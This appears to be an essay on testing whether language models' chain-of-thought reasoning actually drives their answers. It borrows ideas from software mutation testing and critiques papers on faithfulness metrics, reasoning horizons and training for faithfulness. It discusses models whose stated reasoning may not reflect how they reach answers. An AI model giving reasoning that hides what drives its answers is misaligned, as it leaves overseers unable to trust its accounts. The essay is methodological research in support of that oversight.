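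In software, mutants measure whether the tests are adequate, but in an experiment on reasoning the edits themselves have to be adequate, because they test the link between the chain and the answer. This is an inference from the two procedures, but validity and reliability apply well to edits. The rule "delete one step at a time" is not valid for a chain whose steps back each other up, because no edit it allows would reveal that the answer depends on the chain. The rule "change one step in each chain" is not reliable, because Jia and Mu got very different results on hard arithmetic when they changed numbers than when they inserted text.

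### What Weyuker's axioms rule out

Weyuker (1986), in *Axiomatizing software test data adequacy*, listed axioms that any sensible stopping rule should satisfy, and found that only two of the five rules she examined satisfied them all. Three of the axioms are useful for reasoning chains.

The monotonicity axiom requires an adequate test suite to stay adequate when someone adds more tests. The original definition of mutation adequacy violated this axiom because it also required the program to give the right output on every test, so adding one test that the program failed would make an adequate suite inadequate. Weyuker suggested dropping the requirement for correct output.

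A rule such as "edit at least one step in each third of the chain" is monotonic, because a set of edits that satisfies it will still satisfy it after more edits are added. The kill rate, however, can fall as a researcher adds edits, because each one increases the denominator. Adding 50 edits to unimportant sentences will probably lower the rate, even though the experiment still contains all the evidence it had before. This differs from adding a test in software mutation testing, which leaves the set of mutants unchanged, so the mutation score can only rise or stay level. A kill rate therefore can't show whether a researcher has made enough edits.

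Applicability requires every program to have at least one adequate test suite. A rule that demands a test for every line fails this requirement if a program contains a line that no input can reach. Some rules about the flow of data through a program had the same fault, and researchers redefined them. Similarly, a chain without numbers can't satisfy the rule "change a number in every chain". A researcher can repair a rule for chains by requiring only possible edits and reporting how many chains had none.

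Another axiom is that adequate tests of each part of a program do not amount to an adequate test of the whole. The same is true of reasoning chains whose steps back each other up.

Critics including Zweben and Gourlay (1989), in *Comments, with reply, on "Axiomatizing software test data adequacy"*, doubted that such axioms were useful for comparing stopping rules, because Weyuker's don't distinguish between most of the rules. The axioms can show that a rule is bad, but not which of several acceptable rules is best.

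Zhu and Hall later proposed axioms for treating test adequacy as a measurement. One is a law of diminishing returns: the more tests a program has already had, the less a given test can add. In the museum example, the test for age 8 kills four of the seven mutants if it runs first, but only one more if the tests for ages 12 and 30 have already run.

This law fails for experiments on reasoning chains, where one edit can make another more informative. A control edit, such as a paraphrase, used alone, does not show whether answers depend on the chain's content. But once a researcher has found that false numbers change 30% of answers, the same control shows whether most of that 30% is noise. Money for a two hundredth content edit may be better spent on a first control edit.

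### Showing survivors instead of a score

Google uses mutation testing without setting a target score. Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale*, explain that a full score for Google's codebase of about two billion lines would take too much computation. They also found no useful way to present the score to developers, because developers can't tell from it what to do next. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* gives the same reason.

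Google's system mutates only lines that a developer has just changed and that at least one test runs. When colleagues review the change, the system shows them a few of the surviving mutants beside the relevant code. Developers can mark a mutant as "not useful" with one click, and reviewers can ask the author to fix it. The system shows at most seven times as many mutants as there are files in the change, so that people don't stop reading them.

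At first, developers judged 85% of the mutants unproductive. Some were equivalent, and others could be killed, but only by tests that weren't worth writing. For example, one mutant creates a list with room for 16 items instead of 64. A test could detect the difference, but it would check a detail that users never notice, and would fail whenever somebody harmlessly changed it. The developers' complaints led to more than a hundred rules about where not to mutate, such as in code that only writes log messages. Over six years, the productive share rose from 15% to 89%.

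Petrović and colleagues accept that their rules may also suppress some valuable mutants, since the system can generate far more mutants than anyone could read. *What It Would Take to Use Mutation Testing in Industry* (2020) describes a similar system at Facebook that uses a partly automated process to learn which mutations are worth making.

Researchers could adopt the practice of showing survivors. A reader who sees that an edit added "12 is an odd number" to Ana's chain will know that its survival means little, which a rate of 0.40 doesn't show. But researchers can't discard survivors as freely as Google does. Google wants better tests, so ignoring a mutant does little harm. A researcher estimating how often answers depend on chains would bias the estimate by removing survivors that look uninteresting, unless they fixed the rule for removing edits beforehand and applied it to the kills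 as well.

### A stopping rule for edits

A workable rule would require edits to vary in position in the chain, operator, question difficulty and answer format, because the results of earlier experiments changed substantially with each of these. Answer format includes whether the question is open or multiple-choice and whether the chain ends with an answer line. This rule is an inference from those experiments and resembles the coverage rules engineers use for programs.

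Suppose a researcher distinguishes three positions, three operators, two levels of difficulty and two formats. That makes 36 combinations, and 200 edits would put only five or six in each. If none of five edits changes the answer, the true rate could still be as high as 45% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). With 30 edits per combination, the limit falls to about 10%, but the experiment needs 1,080 edits.

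A researcher can test fewer combinations. Nine well-chosen ones are enough to include every pair of conditions, such as late edits on hard questions, at least once. With 200 edits, each of the nine would get about 22, and a combination with no kills would have an upper limit of about 13% on its kill rate. The researcher can also make a narrower claim. A study of only hard arithmetic doesn't need easy questions, but it can't support the claim that "models ignore their reasoning".

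The edits in each combination also need controls, and the researcher should settle the number of edits in advance. Stopping as soon as the rate looks interesting would make the measured rate more extreme than the true one.

### Position and the "reasoning horizon"

*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* shows how hard it is to interpret differences between positions. The researchers put an error into one step of a correct chain, deleted everything after it, and measured how much the model's preference for the right answer weakened. The measure is called normalized logit difference decay, or NLDD:

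NLDD = 100 × (margin with original chain − margin with edited chain) / |margin with original chain|

The margin is the model's raw score for the right answer minus its score for the highest-scoring wrong answer. If an edit reduces the margin from 4 to 1, NLDD is 75. If the edit makes the model more confident in the right answer, NLDD is negative. The researchers divide each margin by a constant meant to make different models comparable, but the constant appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels.

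They define the reasoning horizon as the step, other than the first, where the average NLDD is highest. They report that it falls consistently at 70–85% of the chain's length, that later steps have little or even a harmful effect, and that one could in theory cut those steps. Their results for three small open models are less consistent than that:

| Task | Steps | Horizon, Llama | Horizon, DeepSeek | Horizon, Gemma |
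|---|---|---|---|---|
| School math (GSM8K) | 8 | 6 (75%) | 5 (63%) | 6 (75%) |
| Matching brackets (Dyck-n) | 12 | 11 (92%) | 11 (92%) | 9 (75%) |
| Logic with invented words (PrOntoQA) | 16 | 16 (100%) | 16 (100%) | 11 (69%) |

Only three of the nine values lie between 70% and 85%, and one of those is for Gemma on the bracket task, where its accuracy was 0%. In two cases the horizon is the last step, so there are no later steps that could be unimportant. Any list of averages has a highest value, so finding it doesn't show that the model stops using its chain after that point.

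The answer line may explain some of the pattern. The researchers' example chains end with lines such as "Answer: $18". Suppose Ana's three-line chain goes through the same procedure:

| Corrupted line | What the model sees |
|---|---|
| First | "4 × 3 = 13." |
| Second | "4 × 3 = 12. 20 − 12 = 9." |
| Third | "4 × 3 = 12. 20 − 12 = 8. The answer is 9." |

If the model copies a result from the chain, the second edit may do the most damage because it leaves only a wrong result to copy. The third edit leaves a correct 8 in the chain. The horizon would then fall at line 2 of 3 because that is where the chain first states the result. A model that copies only the last line, as Garcia's small models tended to, would have its horizon at the end, like Llama and DeepSeek on the logic task. The position of the horizon might therefore depend on where the answer appears in the chain and which copy the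 model uses. Repeating the experiment without any line that states the answer would help to settle this.

Deleting the rest of the chain also makes the result harder to interpret, because the edited chain both contains an error and lacks all the later steps, and either could weaken the model's preference. The researchers acknowledge that a small effect may mean only that the earlier steps were already sufficient. Comparing the corrupted chain with a correct chain cut at the same point would isolate the effect of the error.

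The most surprising result is Gemma's on the logic task. It answered 99% of the questions correctly, but its average NLDD was −52.5, so errors in the chain made it more confident. The researchers infer that the chain distracts Gemma from an answer it has already worked out. The edits themselves may be a simpler explanation. One edit changes "Every wumpus is a zumpus" to "No wumpus is a zumpus". A separate example says that Sam is a zumpus and asks whether Sam is a wumpus, and the correct answer is no. If the same edit were made in that example's chain, it would make the "no" more certain, so a model that followed the edited chain perfectly would also become more confident. The researchers intended their edits to change the answer, but each edit needs to be checked to see whether it does.

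### An audit with invented numbers

Suppose a researcher makes 200 edits to chains of thought, and the model's answer changes after 80 of them. Forty of the edits leave the entailed answer unchanged, and all 40 are among the survivors. Another 24 alter an answer line, and all of these change the model's answer. Control edits change the model's answer 10% of the time.

| Stage | Edits | Changed answers | Rate |
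|---|---|---|---|
| All edits | 200 | 80 | 0.40 |
| Without equivalent edits | 160 | 80 | 0.50 |
| Also without answer-line edits | 136 | 56 | 0.41 |
| Corrected for the control rate | 136 | – | 0.35 |

On its own, the 0.40 suggests that answers usually don't depend on the edited step. Excluding edits that could not have mattered raises the figure to 0.50, which suggests that answers depend on the step half the time. But this figure still counts cases where the model may have copied its answer from the last line as dependence on the reasoning. Removing those cases gives 0.41.

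That is almost the same as the raw rate because two errors happened to cancel, but the corrections were still worth making. If only 10 of the edits had been equivalent, the raw rate would still be 0.40, but the next two figures would be 0.42 and 0.34.

The last step uses the formula for chance changes, (0.41 − 0.10)/0.90, which gives 0.35. This does not mean that 35% of the chains are faithful, or that the model uses 35% of its steps.

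The audit found all 40 equivalent edits among the survivors, which is suspicious. If irrelevant edits change 10% of answers, about four of the 40 should have been among the kills, and the probability of finding none there is only about 1.5%. The researcher may have looked for equivalent edits only among the survivors. If a second look found four among the kills, the rate before the control correction would be 52/132, or 0.39, and the final estimate would fall to 0.33.

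The sample is also small. If the 10% came from 200 control edits, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.35 runs from about 0.25 to 0.44, assuming the edits are independent. Several edits to the same chain would not be independent, so the interval would have to be wider.

Finally, the average may hide a large difference between questions. Suppose that half of the 136 edits were on easy questions and changed 10 answers, and the other half were on hard questions and changed 46. With control rates of 2% and 18%, the corrected rates are 0.13 and 0.61. Neither is close to the overall rate of 0.35, and a researcher who used more easy questions would report a much lower overall rate for the same model.

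### What a changed or unchanged answer supports

Suppose a researcher changes 12 to 13 in Ana's chain. If the answer changes, the researcher wants to conclude that it depended on that step. If it stays at 8, the researcher may want to conclude that it didn't. Each conclusion requires several premises:

| Premise | Needed if the answer changes | Needed if it stays the same | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
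| The edit changed the entailed answer | Yes | Yes | Work out the entailed answer before running the model |
| The scoring read both answers correctly | Yes | Yes | Read a sample of replies |
| The answer would have survived an irrelevant edit | Yes | No | Make control edits in the same place |
| The model did not copy an altered answer line | Yes | No | Remove the answer line |
| The original result does not remain elsewhere in the chain | No | Yes | Change it everywhere it appears |
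| The model did not notice the error and repair it | No | Yes | Look for open corrections; silent ones are hard to detect |

If the model answers 7 and the first four premises hold, the answer depended on the number in the chain. Because 7 is the entailed answer, a few repeated runs may be enough to establish this for one question. They would not show that the chain is faithful, that it helped the model get the right answer, or that the model treats other questions the same way.

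An answer that stays at 8 supports much less. If all the relevant premises except the last one hold, the researcher may conclude that the model can reach 8 despite an error in that step. To draw the stronger conclusion that the model did not use the step in the original chain, the researcher also needs evidence against silent repair. Text alone rarely provides that evidence, so Kang and colleagues had to examine the model's internal processing. A claim about the whole chain also requires editing several steps together.

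Software testing has the same asymmetry. Zhu, Hall and May begin their survey with Edsger Dijkstra's 1972 remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Similarly, editing a chain can show that an answer depends on it much more convincingly than it can show that the answer doesn't. But researchers who publish surprising results about chains usually want to prove that the answer doesn't depend on them.

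Readers can check these premises only if a paper gives them enough detail. It should state which operators the researchers used and where, with examples of both changed and unchanged answers, and whether they kept, deleted or regenerated the text after each edit. It should also state who wrote the original chains and whether they contained answer lines. The counts in the audit table matter more than the final rate, since a reader who disagrees about which edits are equivalent can use them to recalculate it. The paper should also report the control rate, accuracy from the question alone, and the number of replies with no readable answer.

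### Training a model to raise the score

Developers could also use these measures as targets, and train models to make their answers depend more on their chains. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, do this in two stages. First, they train the model on chains that argue for a different answer, and reward it for giving that answer. They also train it to keep to the chain's answer when the question contains a misleading cue or is missing. Then, when the model is about to answer, they block its attention to the question, so that it has to work from the chain and the answer options. (For true-or-false questions, they block 80% of the question.)

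They tested three models on four question sets, using two of the tests from 2023 and two further measures. The first further measure replaces the chain with a chain for another answer. The second replaces the question but keeps the chain, and a changed answer counts against the model. Their method had the best combined score in all 12 settings, on average 37% above the strongest competing method. The gains carried over to question sets the models had not trained on, where the combined score averaged 0.650, compared with 0.366 for untrained models.

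Whether the gains from training carry over to other measures is a different matter. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B on the easy science questions from ARC:

| Method | Filler tokens | Early answering | Chain replaced | Question replaced (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.042 | 0.029 | 0.962 | 0.358 |
| Training only | 0.078 | 0.037 | 0.994 | 0.230 |
| Blocking only | 0.610 | 0.266 | 0.968 | 0.018 |
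| Both | 0.636 | 0.281 | 0.976 | 0.002 |

Training improved the two measures that resemble the training examples but barely changed the other two, where nearly all the gain came from blocking, which needs no training. With the question hidden and dots in place of the chain, the model can do little but guess among the options, so its answer is bound to change often. Blocking creates real dependence because the model has to go through the chain, but that dependence comes from how the researchers run the model. The higher score is therefore not evidence that the model has learned to rely on what it writes.

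Some of the scores probably also reflect unreadable answers. StrategyQA has only two possible answers, so guessing would change about half of them. But replacing the chain with dots changed 92.6% of the original Qwen3-8B's answers, and 99.8% with both stages. Replies without a clear "true" or "false" would produce such high rates if the scoring counted them as changes. Blocking was meant to reduce the question's direct influence, but on the same question set, replacing the question changed more answers than before for both Llama (48.0%, up from 38.2%) and Qwen (36.6%, up from 19.8%).

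Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, directly tested whether improving a model's score on one measure improves its scores on others. They had three small models write 40 chains of thought for each question, scored the chains on one measure, and trained the model to write chains like the best one. In half of the experiments, they also trained the model to avoid writing chains like the worst one. The measures included the four tests from 2023 and a "parametric" test, which makes the model unlearn the knowledge in one step of the chain and checks whether the answer changes.

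Training on one of the four 2023 tests improved the score on another in two thirds of comparisons (96 of 144). If the measures had nothing in common, about half would have improved by chance. The clearest conflict was that training on the adding-mistakes test worsened the paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues suggest that a model does well on the paraphrasing test by keeping its answer, but does well on the other three by changing it. A model that simply became less sure of everything could improve on those three, which is a good reason not to use them as targets without a control.

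Sun and colleagues recommend the parametric measure as the more reliable target. When they trained on it, the other measures improved in 47 of 55 comparisons (85%), while training on the 2023 tests improved the parametric measure in 40 of 48 (83%). The 55 comparisons exclude one combination of model and training method on LogiQA, where four of the five other measures got worse, but the 48 include it. When it is counted in both directions, the rates are 80% and 83%, so these counts don't show that either target is more reliable. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that all these measures are proxies, with no definitive measure of faithfulness to check them against.

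A higher score may not be desirable. At Google, a test for the starting size of a list would kill another mutant but make the test suite worse. Likewise, a model that learns to follow any chain it reads will answer 7 after "4 × 3 = 13", which raises its score, but it may also follow its own mistakes instead of correcting them. A developer who trains a model on one kind of edit should therefore test it on other kinds, on paraphrases and on undisclosed hints, and check that it still notices errors such as "4 × 3 = 13".
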